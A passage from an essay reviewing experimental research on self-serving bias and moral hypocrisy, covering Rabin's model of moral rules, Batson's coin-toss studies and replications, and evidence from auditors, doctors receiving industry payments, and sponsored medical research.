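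Allocators did not know whether the seller had accepted a side payment. Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens and others only two. The sellers did not know about this limit, so it could not have affected how honestly they behaved. Allocators who could take more did take more, and they were also more likely to say that the seller had accepted the side payment.

Selfish people may expect selfishness from everyone, which would link taking to suspicion even without self-deception. But Di Tella and colleagues randomly assigned the limits on how much allocators could take, so this expectation cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Some allocators may still have reported suspicions they did not hold so that they would look justified.

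Research on blaming victims offers similar evidence, but Rabin thought it supported his theory only weakly. People may blame a victim to excuse themselves from helping, but also because the idea that innocent people suffer frightens them. Rabin suspected that fear mattered more.

### Morality as a constraint

Rabin's 1995 paper, reissued unrevised in 2019, gives a single explanation for why people would avoid or bend information in these ways. He distinguishes between two people who behave identically as long as their beliefs stay fixed.

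Both are considering something enjoyable that may harm others, such as buying grapes that exploited workers may have picked. Let *v*, between 0 and 1, be how much they enjoy it. The harm has size 1 if it occurs, and *q* is the probability that it does.

- One person has moral *preferences*. She cares about the harm itself, so buying is worth *v* − *q* to her, and she buys when *q* is no greater than *v*.
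- The other has a moral *rule*. She cares about her own enjoyment, but she will not do anything that is too likely to cause harm. Rabin sets her limit at *v*, so she too buys when *q* is no greater than *v*, and when she buys she enjoys the full *v*.

Someone who knew the beliefs of a person who prefers to act morally and a person who treats morality as a constraint couldn't tell them apart by what they bought. The difference appears when they can choose what to learn, because, Rabin writes, people pursue what they prefer and try to get round constraints.

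Suppose *v* is 0.5 and, of every 100 products on sale, 60 cause harm. Free and complete information is available. The person with moral preferences always uses it because she wants to avoid the harm, so she buys only the 40 harmless products.

The person with a rule starts with a 60% chance of harm, which is over her limit, so she needs some information before she can buy. But she wants an inquiry that clears as many products as possible, and complete information would clear only 40 of 100. An inquiry that catches only the most blatant third of the harmful products, 20 of the 60, suits her better. It clears 40 harmless products and 40 harmful ones, so the chance of harm is 50%, which her rule permits. She buys all 80, and 40 of them do harm. If the chance of harm had been 40% at the start, she would have bought all 100 without inquiring.

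In this example the rule-follower never believes anything false. She thinks half of what she buys may be harmful, and she is right. Her bias lies in which questions she chooses to ask. Rabin did not think people reasoned this perfectly, but he assumed it to show that careful reasoning alone would not remove the problem.

His two models, and the simpler idea that people care only about themselves, lead to different predictions.

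| | Has moral preferences | Follows a moral rule | Is purely selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free information about harm | Wants it | Avoids it if it could forbid what she wants to do | Has no use for it |
| Unwelcome facts that she cannot avoid | Make no difference, because she would have looked anyway | Can change what she does | Make no difference |
| Full freedom to choose what to consider | Less harm | More harm | Makes no difference |
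| Thinking about principles before knowing her own interest | Makes no difference | Improves her conduct | Makes no difference |

The wiggle-room results support the middle column, but only for some people. In the pooled figures, 45% of participants chose selfishly even when they knew the consequences, and 39% chose fairly even when they could have avoided knowing. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, the remaining 16% or so are people whose generosity depended on knowing the consequences. In Dana and colleagues' original experiment, this share was 37%. Rabin himself expected the preference model to be adequate for many purposes.

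Rabin's model implies that open-mindedness can lead people to do less good. He imagines two religions with the same ideals. One tells its followers to give to beggars according to a single crude sign of need, and the other asks them to use their judgment. Followers who use their judgment can consider more relevant facts, but they can also look for reasons to keep their money. If the crude sign is accurate enough, the dogmatic religion does more good. A person who weighs her own career case by case is in the same position as the followers who use their judgment.

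The rule-follower's bias depends on her not applying her rule to her own inquiries. Rabin showed that if she also required herself to gather information honestly, she would behave just like the person with moral preferences. He was uncomfortable assuming that people consciously decide to stay ignorant so as to feel justified. He therefore hoped that pointing out the bias to people might reduce it, but when Babcock and Loewenstein's group warned bargainers about it, the warning had no effect by itself.

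### Judging before or after learning one's interest

Rabin's other suggestion, which he called moral priming, has done better. He proposed getting people to think through a principle before they know whether it will work against them, because they may not be clever enough to argue themselves out of it later. His main evidence was the accident case, where bargainers who read the file before learning their roles mostly settled.

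Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen looked for the same effect in paid advice. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned about the commission after evaluating the investments, just before giving their advice, gave less biased advice than those who learned about it before evaluating them.

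Both groups knew about the commission when they made the recommendation, and both stood to gain equally by lying. If the advisers had simply been dishonest, the two groups should have given the same advice. The difference suggests that the commission worked partly by changing how advisers judged the investments, and that a judgment already made is harder to sway. Haisley and Weber's participants, whose earlier view of ambiguity kept them honest, fit this pattern.

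*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports experiments with more than 9,000 participants in which advisers chose whether to see their incentive before or after assessing what they were recommending. About 30% preferred to see it afterward, which limited their ability to distort their beliefs. Over 40% preferred to see it first, and some were willing to give up money to do so.

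The researchers then randomly assigned people to the order they wanted or to the other one. Seeing the incentive later curbed self-serving advice only among people who had asked to see it later. This seriously limits the order effect as a remedy, because imposing it may not help the people who need it most. The results also make it harder to call the bias wholly unconscious, because many participants seem to have had some idea that seeing the incentive first would let them give self-serving advice.

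Most professionals cannot form a judgment before learning their stake in it, because they learn the salary along with the job. For someone already employed, the nearest equivalent would be a written record of what she thought before the offer, if she has one. If she was willing to reread it, it would constrain her about as much as their first opinions constrained Haisley and Weber's participants.

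### Why looking inward does not reveal the bias

The bargainers who thought themselves immune despite the warning were showing the bias blind spot, which Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named in 2002. The researchers described common biases, including self-serving ones, to Stanford students and asked them how much each applied to themselves and to the average American. The students thought they were less affected than the average American.

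In another of their studies, participants rated themselves on various good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than their peers. Pronin, Lin and Ross then explained that people commonly overrate themselves and asked whether the ratings had been accurate. Only 24% conceded that their ratings might have been too flattering, while 63% said they had been objective and 13% said they had been too modest.

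Pronin and Matthew Kugler explained in 2007 why people miss their own bias. When people judge whether somebody else is biased, they look at that person's behavior. When they judge themselves, they search their thoughts for a selfish motive, and if they find none, they conclude that they are unbiased. Giving observers a record of the other person's thoughts did not remove this difference, because the observers trusted those thoughts less than their own. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after reading about how much of human judgment happens outside awareness.

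Introspection cannot reveal a bias if the stake has already affected which evidence a person gathered and how closely she checked it. An employee who examines her conscience finds her reasons for staying in her job, and they may be good ones. But she won't see the questions she never asked, or notice that she checked an objection three times when she would have checked a supporting argument once.

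A 1979 experiment suggests that people can fail to notice what they have perceived. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played participants recordings of voices and measured the electrical response of their skin. Some participants did not recognise their own voice, although their skin reacted to it. Rabin took this as evidence that people can screen out an unpleasant signal without knowing it, but a skin response is an indirect sign of what a person has perceived.

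Colleagues may not help either. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann argues in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that a person can keep a biased belief far more easily when all of his peers share it. Colleagues often share the stake too, since they all benefit when the company's value rises. In *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes* (2021, journal version 2025), Kogan, Schneider and Weber found that people process news about shared outcomes self-servingly, much as they do news about their own.

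### Plain selfishness and ordinary error

Some of what looks like bias may be deliberate. A participant who doesn't press the button may know that he is dodging an obligation, and an allocator may invent a suspicion to look better.

Psychologists such as Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that many beliefs that seem motivated instead come from ordinary mistakes. Most drivers, for example, may think they are better than average because they notice their own precautions and not other people's. As Rabin mentions, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly had found that husbands and wives each tended to believe they started more of the couple's fights. A flattering motive cannot explain this, since nobody wants to believe it, but people remember their own part better.

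In *Motivated Errors* (2017), Exley and Judd Kessler tested whether such misjudgments are just errors by varying whether a mistake would be useful. They found that people make simple mistakes when judging what their choices are worth to others if the mistakes excuse a selfish choice, and that these errors shrink when people have nothing to gain from them. So a mistake that looks like a limit of intelligence can be partly motivated. This does not show that every error is motivated, but a familiar reasoning error in someone's defense of their own conduct does not rule out bias.

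Selfishness is hard to tell from self-deception, even when participants explain their choices. Almost a quarter of the people who divided money unfairly in Konow's experiment wrote that they doubted whether the other person existed. One reasoned that any money he did not keep would be wasted, but when he later divided two strangers' earnings, with nothing to gain, he split them evenly. Konow could not tell whether the doubts were sincere or a convenient excuse. Excluding these participants raises the share of unfairness he attributes to self-deception from 57% to 71%.

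## Do people try to be fair, or to look fair?

Konow's participants could tell themselves that they deserved a higher rate per letter, or that their partner did not exist. The psychologist Daniel Batson studied what people do when they have fewer excuses. His participants knew what each person stood to gain, and most agreed on a fair way to decide the outcome. But they carried it out alone, and as far as they knew, nobody was checking.

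Batson distinguishes two motives for behaving well. Moral integrity is the desire to be moral, and moral hypocrisy is the desire to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. His use of "hypocrisy" refers to a person's goal, whereas the everyday use refers to preaching one thing and doing another. A hypocrite in Batson's sense will behave well whenever that is the only way to appear moral, and the person he wants to convince may be himself. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) reviews his experiments and reports considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little of integrity.

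### The task-assignment experiment

A student comes to the laboratory and learns that she and another student, whom she will never meet, will each do one of two tasks. One task earns raffle tickets for a $30 prize. The other earns nothing, and the instructions call it rather dull. The experimenter asks her to decide who does which and leaves her alone. She reads that the other student will not know that she decided. (The other student does not exist.) Afterwards she says what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been, and rates from 1 to 9 how morally right her own way was.

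*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In the first, the instructions did not mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 participants gave themselves the good task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) gives average morality ratings of 4.4 for people who took the good task and 8.4 for people who gave it away. This looks like ordinary selfishness, which the participants more or less admitted.

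In the second study, participants were also told that most people think it fairest to give both students an equal chance, and were given a coin. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the good task.

Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 11 of them include nine or more wins, so a result that lopsided should happen about 1% of the time. With average luck, five of the ten people would have won the good task. If those five kept it, four of the five who lost took it anyway.

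According to Sie, 90% of the people who did not use the coin also took the good task, so the coin did not improve the other student's chances of getting it. But people who tossed the coin and took the good task rated their conduct 7.11 on average, while those who took it without tossing rated theirs 3.56.

### Variations

In the third 1997 study, participants could accept or ignore a task assignment made by the experimenter instead of by a coin flip. They accepted it significantly more often when it gave them the good task.

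Other versions of the experiment changed what participants could gain by looking fair or lose by being fair. When they learned that the other student would hear how the tasks had been assigned, 80% used the coin, but participants got the better task just as often. When mistakes could lead to electric shocks, only 30% used the coin, and everybody took the better task.

A plain coin leaves some room for honest confusion, since a person may not decide what each side means until after it lands. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and four colleagues removed this ambiguity by labelling the coin to show who would get the good task, but the results were no fairer. Across Batson's coin studies, 85 to 90% of those who tossed the coin gave themselves the good task, according to Defever's *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (2016).

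The 1999 paper's next experiment used a mirror, because earlier research had found that people cheat less on tests when they can see themselves. Ten participants tossed the coin while facing the mirror, and five of them took the good task, which is the average result for a fair coin. Among those who did not toss, the share taking the good task also fell, to 62%.

In a third study, the researchers kept the mirror but dropped the reminder about fairness, and the mirror no longer made people fairer. Of the 14 people in this condition, four said the most moral thing was to take the good task oneself, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. Batson and his colleagues concluded that people who had to compare their conduct with a standard before they had committed to one chose a standard that fitted what they had done.

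Batson also tested the Golden Rule by having some participants spend a minute imagining themselves in the other student's place. He describes the results in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an online discussion of his 2016 book *What's Wrong with Morality?* Among participants who tossed the coin, 67% of those who had done the exercise took the good task, compared with 85% of those who had not. But among those who did not toss, the exercise raised the figure from 64% to 89%, and overall it had no statistically significant effect. Batson suspects that because both students faced the same two tasks, imagining the other's position reminded participants of their own.

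Batson started a second group off with an unfair advantage. They would earn two raffle tickets for each correct answer and the other student would earn none, but they could choose to switch to one ticket each. Of those who first imagined themselves in the other's place, 83% switched, compared with 38% of the rest. Batson does not claim this proves integrity, because the exercise may have made the unfairness so obvious that switching was the only way left to look fair.

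### Two ways to deceive oneself

Batson considered two ways someone could ignore the result of a coin flip and still feel moral. They could misperceive the act as moral, for example by being vague about which side came up, or they could see the act accurately but avoid comparing it with their moral standards.

Labelling the coin should have stopped people from misreading the flip in their own favour, but it made no difference. Placing a mirror in front of them should have made it harder to avoid comparing their behaviour with their moral standards, and the unfairness disappeared. The 1999 paper therefore concluded that people mainly avoid this comparison, but the evidence for this is the behaviour of ten people in front of a mirror.

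In *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the idea that honest winners accounted for the high self-ratings. The average of 7.11 had covered everyone who tossed the coin and took the good task, including those who won it honestly. To see who cheated, the researchers used coloured labels and watched the coin through a small gap in the paper covering a window. Participants who lost and took the good task anyway rated their conduct at 5.56, while those who never tossed rated theirs at 3.89. Tossing the coin seems to have made the cheats feel more moral, much as in moral licensing, where doing something that seems good leaves people feeling freer to act badly. The paper also found no support for the idea that participants cheated because they weren't thinking about the social standard of fairness.

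### A larger repetition

These studies were small. The largest replication among them that used Batson's own materials was Defever's master's thesis at Michigan State University, with 161 students. They used the labelled coin and read the reminder about fairness, and a camera recorded how the coin fell. Defever suspected that the mirror had worked because people react to anything resembling a pair of watching eyes, so some students faced one mirror and others were surrounded by thirteen.

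| | People who tossed the coin | Of these, took the good task |
|---|---|---|
| Batson and colleagues, 1997, no mirror | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Batson and colleagues, 1999, one mirror | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Defever, no mirror | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Defever, one mirror | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Defever, thirteen mirrors | 20 | 14 (70%) |

Overall, 57 of the 81 students who tossed the coin took the good task. A fair coin would give a result that lopsided less than once in a thousand tries, so the central finding held up. The recordings show that 16 of the 57 had lost the toss. The other 41 had won, so at most 40 students lost, and at least two in five of the losers ignored the result. That is a lot of cheating, but probably less than the four in five that the 1997 figures imply.

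Mirrors made no difference to how often people gave themselves the better task. If about 70% of people who toss a coin do so, a group of ten will include five or fewer of them roughly 15% of the time, so the 1999 mirror result could easily have been chance. Without that result, there is little evidence that people cheat by avoiding comparing their behavior with their standards.

The self-ratings also differ in the larger sample. Among students who took the good task, honest winners rated their conduct at 7.71, losers who took it anyway at 5.06 and those who never tossed at 4.32. Defever reports that the winners differed reliably from the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. The high ratings among students who tossed the coin therefore came mostly from those who had won, which is the explanation that the 2002 paper rejected. Of the 16 cheats, 13 still said that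 the most moral way to decide was to toss the coin or give the good task away, so they had not convinced themselves that taking it was right.

Many of them may not have been deceiving themselves. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) ran three studies with 256 people, using a game in which one person divides money with another who has no say. Participants were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. People who accept a coin on that condition seem to know in advance that they may want to cheat, like the advisers who gave up money to see their commission first. An earlier version of the paper (Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch, 2013) includes a fourth study, in which making people more aware of how common such hypocrisy was in their situation reduced it. Warning bargainers about their bias had not reduced it, which would make sense if the bargainers were sincere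 and the people in these studies were not.

### Judging oneself and judging a stranger

A self-rating of 7 means little without knowing how people would rate the same act by somebody else. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, made this comparison in 2007. Their participants could assign an easy task and a tedious one by a random procedure or by personal choice. About 88% skipped the random procedure and gave themselves the easy task (Northeastern University, 2007). They judged this much more mildly than other participants judged a stranger who did the same. Participants were just as lenient towards a stranger who shared some trivial characteristic with them.

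A second experiment tested whether people are lenient towards themselves immediately or only after some thought. It had 94 participants, according to *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, a journalist's account. Some of them had to keep a string of digits in mind while they judged, which left less attention for reasoning. Northeastern University (2008) reports that these participants rated their own unfair act as harshly as others rated a stranger's. DeSteno concluded that people react against unfairness even when it is their own, and that excusing it comes afterwards and takes effort. This fits Kunda's view that people have to find a justification before they can believe what they want to.

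Later evidence on mental load is more mixed. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), researchers in China had 150 students rate how acceptable various misdeeds were, imagining that they or someone else had committed them. Normally, the students rated their own misdeeds about half a point more acceptable. Memorising a complicated string cut the gap to 0.03 points, but a tiring exercise in self-control doubled it to about one point. In a further study, students in a bad mood became more lenient towards themselves even while memorising strings. Ratings of imagined misdeeds are also weaker evidence than judgments of real ones.

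The 2007 result has held up less well. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated the study online, using an analysis plan published in advance. It had 610 American participants, compared with 76 participants in the original, and did not reproduce the original findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science article *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally thought that members of another group had assigned the tasks as fairly as they themselves had. Only those who identified strongly with their newly assigned group favoured their own side.

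Robertson and colleagues then ran the experiment with 606 Democrats and Republicans, who judged members of the other party less fair than members of their own. So people seem to judge rivals harshly, but there is weaker evidence for the simpler claim that they excuse in themselves what they condemn in any stranger than for the finding that they cheat with the coin.

### Does fairness require a coin?

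Sie doubts that Batson's participants did anything wrong by taking the good task. She imagines someone kneeling on a pavement to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries. The helper notices an expensive-looking bracelet. If a second helper kneeling beside her sees it at the same time, tossing a coin for it seems natural. But if the second helper is still hurrying over, the first owes her nothing, though it would be kind to share. Batson's participant is more like the first helper in the second case, since luck has given her the choice and the other student is absent. The experimenters' talk of fairness then suggests to her that she and the other student have equal claims.

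On this reading, a self-rating of 4.4 means "I could have been more generous," which most people would say about most days. Similarly, in the 1999 study without the reminder, the people who said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks may have seen the situation more accurately without a prompt from the experimenters, rather than bending their standards.

In the Syndicate discussion, Batson answers a related complaint by saying he doesn't claim to know what morality requires. He counts any principles, ideals or virtues a person holds as moral, and studies why people fail to live up to them. In Defever's sample, 72% said the most moral course was to flip the coin or give the good task away, 8% said the decision was not a moral matter, and only two of the 161 people said one should take the good task. But asking for "the most moral way" encourages people to describe an ideal, and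 perhaps few of them think they have a duty to meet it.

Sie's objection works well against the first 1997 study, and against calling the people who never touched the coin hypocrites. It is less convincing about those who tossed the coin, lost and took the good task anyway. The first helper is free to keep the bracelet without a toss, but if she tosses for it in private, loses, keeps it and thinks better of herself for having tossed, something has gone wrong. Sie accepts that some participants deceived themselves, but she thinks their self-deception shows how much people care about morality, since a principle they might reject on reflection still influenced them this strongly.

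### Weakness of will

A participant may also toss the coin in good faith, lose, and find that she can't bear to give up the raffle tickets. Batson and his colleagues call this overpowered integrity, because she meant to be fair but her motive was too weak. To test for it, they let participants either toss the coin themselves or have the experimenter toss it, which would remove any chance to cheat. A hypocrite should avoid the experimenter's toss, while a person who means to be fair has no reason to. Sie reports that 80% of those who decided to use a coin chose the experimenter's toss.

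When the dull task carried a threat of mild electric shocks, the figure dropped to 25%, and half of all participants simply took the good task. Batson and Elizabeth Thompson thought that setting morality aside whenever it conflicts with self-interest is "tantamount to having no real principles at all". That seems too strong, because the participants had kept to the fair method when it might mean fewer raffle tickets for them, and most people abandon their principles if the personal consequences are bad enough.

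The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with Lönnqvist and colleagues, whose participants accepted a coin only if they could fudge the result. The first group stood to lose raffle tickets and the second cash. If the cash mattered more, both results are consistent with people choosing an honest procedure only when they have little to lose. Neither experiment can show how many people try to be fair and how many only try to look fair.

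In the Syndicate discussion, the psychologist Lidewij Niezink questioned whether students dividing raffle tickets reveal much about serious moral choices. She proposed asking people to describe, in detail, real occasions when they had acted well or badly. Batson replied that an experiment is like a caricature, which distorts a face to bring out its essential features. He doubted that people could report their own motives. His example was John Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, who promises his dying father to look after his stepmother and half-sisters. Dashwood first plans to give the sisters three thousand pounds, then reasons his way down to occasional neighbourly help, sincerely believing that he is keeping his word. Batson granted that his raffle tickets would hardly interest middle-aged executives and that his results should be applied to other people with caution.

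### What the toss proves about the person who tosses

Someone who tosses a coin for the good task appears to risk losing it, but risks nothing if they can ignore the result. In Defever's study, 57 students tossed a coin and took the good task, though 16 of them had lost the toss. An observer who believed that all 57 had won would have been wrong about 28% of them. Some of the 41 winners would also have cheated if they had lost. At least two in five of the losers cheated, and since chance decided who won, it is reasonable to assume that the winners would have cheated at the same rate. By that estimate, fewer than half of the 57 would have accepted a loss. Only the students who lost and gave the good task away showed that they meant to abide by the coin.

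Other people do not seem to distinguish between being fair and looking fair. Lönnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz (2015), in *On why hypocrisy thrives*, let participants punish someone who made them an unfair offer and blamed it on a coin toss. How much they punished did not depend on whether anyone could verify the toss or whether they believed it had taken place.

Suppose an employee of a frontier AI developer spends a month reading her industry's critics, talking to friends who disagree with her and writing out the case for leaving, then decides to stay. Her effort is evidence of integrity only if some result would have made her leave, since she could have done the same work while certain to stay. It would be better evidence if she told a friend beforehand what that result would be. An earlier occasion on which she reached an unwelcome conclusion and gave something up because of it would count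 for more. If she has never reached one, that does not make her a hypocrite, since an honest person whose reasons happened to be good would have the same record.

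## Are trained professionals protected from the bias?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, who stood to gain a few dollars or some raffle tickets. Trained professionals might do better, because they know their subject well enough to spot a weak argument and have been taught that impartiality is a duty. The Pennsylvania teachers' negotiators also knew their subject and still chose comparison districts that helped their own side, but their job was to take a side, while auditors, doctors and researchers have a duty not to.

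### Auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them, but the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can switch to another auditor. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), written after a series of American financial scandals, proposed "moral seduction theory" to explain why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 working auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms.

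The auditors read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor who might buy into it. They then judged whether the company's accounts complied with the rules. Those told they worked for the company approved 29% of the accounts, and those told they worked for the investor approved 21%.

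The rules are the same whoever pays, so the client should have made no difference to the auditors' judgments. The gap was small, but the auditors had little reason to favour anyone, because the cases were hypothetical and no real client would read the answers. They also had reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. A real client might have swayed them more. On the other hand, the experiment had no neutral group, so the auditors working for the investor may have been too strict.

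Neither age nor years in the job affected the auditors' answers. This is only modest evidence that experience does not protect people from the bias, because the average participant was 29 and had five years' experience. Moore and his colleagues also do not say whether the gap between the two groups was smaller among the more experienced auditors.

The auditors may have answered as they thought a company's auditor would, without believing their answers. To find out what people in such a role believe, the researchers recruited members of the public and put them in groups of four. One person owned a fictional company, another wanted to buy it, and each had an agent. All four read the same information. The buyer and the seller each stated publicly what the company was worth, and the agents either endorsed their client's figure or offered their own. Each agent was then asked to be as impartial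 as possible in giving a private valuation, seen only by the experimenter. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. As in the accident case, these figures were probably sincere, because they were private and the agents could earn a bonus for accuracy. When the researchers asked how far their role had moved their figure, the sellers' agents guessed $0.89 million upwards and the buyers' agents $0.13 million downwards. Together, these guesses account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

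Some agents earned a flat $9, some shared in their client's result, and some depended on the client to award them future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. In another experiment, every agent earned the flat fee, and the researchers varied whether agents never met their client, sat beside them, or spent a few minutes getting to know them. The sellers' agents still gave valuations about $5.2 million higher than the buyers' agents did, and the amount of contact with the client made no significant difference. Of the agents in this experiment, 57% bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the figures were.

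Agents on a flat fee gained nothing from a high or low price, so their bias was not strictly self-serving and looks more like the loyalty of the Dartmouth and Princeton students. Moore and colleagues think that answering to someone with an obvious preference was enough to produce it. The experiment does not show that money is harmless, though, because the sums were tiny and, with 56 agents divided among six groups, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

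### Doctors

Drug and device makers pay American doctors for speeches and advice, and often buy them lunch. General payments of this kind totaled $3.92 billion in 2025, in addition to about $9.5 billion for research, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026).

Doctors who receive payments linked to a drug prescribe more of it, but that may be because companies target the doctors who already prescribe the most. A 2026 review of painkiller prescribing, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, found that larger or more frequent payments were associated with more opioid prescribing. According to the review, this pattern could also arise if companies target doctors with more patients. More than half of 36 earlier studies of payments and prescribing did not account for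 targeting at all.

Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, compared each doctor's prescribing before and after a company payment. They linked payment records to cancer treatment under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, for more than 20,000 doctors between 2014 and 2018. Spending on a drug rose by 4% in the year after a doctor received a payment connected with it. The rise began in the month of the payment and faded within a year. Such a sudden jump would be unlikely if companies were merely paying doctors who already favored their drugs.

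Almost all the payments (97%) were meals, and 90% were worth less than $35. Carey and colleagues found no improvement in patients' survival and could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points. Survival should have improved if the doctors had learned something useful from the sales representatives who usually explain the drug at these meals. After a payment, doctors also began giving cancer drugs to patients who were already less likely to die.

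This is good evidence that the visits change what doctors do and that patients gain little from it, but it does not show why doctors change. A doctor may want to please the person who bought lunch, or may sincerely believe a one-sided presentation, as someone who was given no lunch might. The effect is also small. For a doctor who would normally use a drug 25 times a year, a 4% increase is one more use, which she could hardly detect by examining her own decisions.

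Some doctors do seem to resist the bias. Huang, Li and Basu (2025), in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, studied 267 primary care doctors and cardiologists who each made 25 decisions about dividing money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. They classed 18% as altruistic, meaning that these doctors gave clearly more weight to the stranger's gain than to their own. The other doctors received $1,775 a year more in industry payments, after adjusting for age, specialty and similar differences.

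A year after doctors first received a payment for a given drug, the altruistic ones were making about three fewer prescription claims for it than otherwise expected, and the others about two and a half more. The gap was widest for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, which have close substitutes. It mostly disappeared for heart drugs, which have fewer alternatives and often a clearer benefit, and cardiologists prescribed more after a payment whether they were altruistic or not.

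So good intentions may protect people, but the standard for counting as altruistic was very high. A doctor who valued a stranger's gain exactly as much as her own would have counted as non-altruistic. The altruistic group also contained only 48 doctors, and their fall in prescribing was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the possibility that their prescribing was already on a different trend. The rise among the other doctors remained significant after the same adjustment.

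### How doctors justify the gifts

Doctors in training work long hours for modest pay, often with large debts, and many feel they have earned gifts from industry. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Because I'm Worth It* (2010), tested whether that feeling changes what doctors find acceptable. They sent a survey about "quality of life" and values to American trainees in pediatrics and family medicine, and 301 gave usable answers. One group rated the acceptability of ten kinds of dealings with industry, such as taking gifts for personal use. Before giving the same ratings, a second group answered questions about their sleep, hours, salary and debt, and a third answered those questions and then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts.

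On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the acceptability of gifts at an average of 2.86 in the first group, 3.13 in the second and 3.44 in the third. Most trainees rejected the excuse, but reading it still made gifts seem more acceptable, especially to those who rejected it. Trainees who accepted the excuse found gifts fairly acceptable in every group.

The trainees' sense of sacrifice was easy to alter. Some saw salary options starting at "$0–$100k", so they all fell into the lowest bands. Others saw options running from "$0–$20k" to "$50k+", which put a typical salary of about $42,000 near the top. Half of the first group described their working conditions as okay or worse, compared with 37% of the second.

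This study shows only a change in what trainees called acceptable, since nobody in it took a gift or wrote a prescription. But Sah and Loewenstein randomly assigned which questions each trainee read, so the reminders must have caused the change. The reminders had no bearing on whether a gift might affect a patient's treatment.

Doctors are much more likely to see the influence of gifts on their colleagues than on themselves. A survey by Steinman and colleagues, cited in *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, found that 61% of American trainees thought drug promotion did not affect them, while 16% thought the same of their colleagues. If the 61% were right about themselves, most of their colleagues would be unaffected too. *Conflict of Interest*, a survey of breast cancer specialists in Iran, found that at least a third said they would accept a trip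 from a drug company, though most denied that promotion affected their prescribing.

Patients are more suspicious of drug company gifts than doctors are. *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*, a Japanese study, found that 56.2% of the public thought restaurant meals from drug companies influence doctors, compared with 10.5% of doctors. The cancer study found an effect even from meals costing less than $35, though the public may be overestimating an effect that doctors know to be slight. Eric Campbell, a professor of medicine at the University of Colorado, argues in Shaw (2026), *Promoting Drugs to Doctors*, that small gifts can work better than large ones because they do not put people on their guard.

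Other doctors accept that payments have an influence but say that money from rival companies cancels out. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* (2026) cites some support for this from earlier research on the committees that advise the American drug regulator, in which members with ties to one company seemed biased but those with ties to several competitors seemed less so. But even if rival payments cancel out between two brands, they might still make a doctor more likely to prescribe an expensive new drug instead of an old one, or to treat a patient who could do without treatment.

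Loewenstein also helped test whether professionals judge conflict-of-interest rules fairly. He had heard doctors object to a hospital's new policy and wondered whether their objections would sound as ridiculous if the policy seemed to concern another field. Carnegie Mellon University reports that doctors showed a bias and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger one. He concluded that professionals should help write such policies but not be solely in charge of them.

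### Analysts and sponsored research

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. By a widely repeated count, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it had rated its shares a buy less than a month earlier. Many analysts worked for banks that hoped to sell services to the companies they covered, so the episode became a standard example of a conflict of interest. On its own it is weak evidence of bias, because Enron had deceived the market about its finances and an analyst with nothing to gain could have been fooled too. To judge whether the conflict affected the ratings, one would need to know how analysts without it rated the same shares.

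Medical research allows that comparison, because companies, governments and universities all run trials of the same kinds of product. The most thorough review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers published up to 2015. Studies with industry sponsors reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they more often adequately hid from participants and researchers who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies, which suggests that some of the difference arises when researchers interpret their results.

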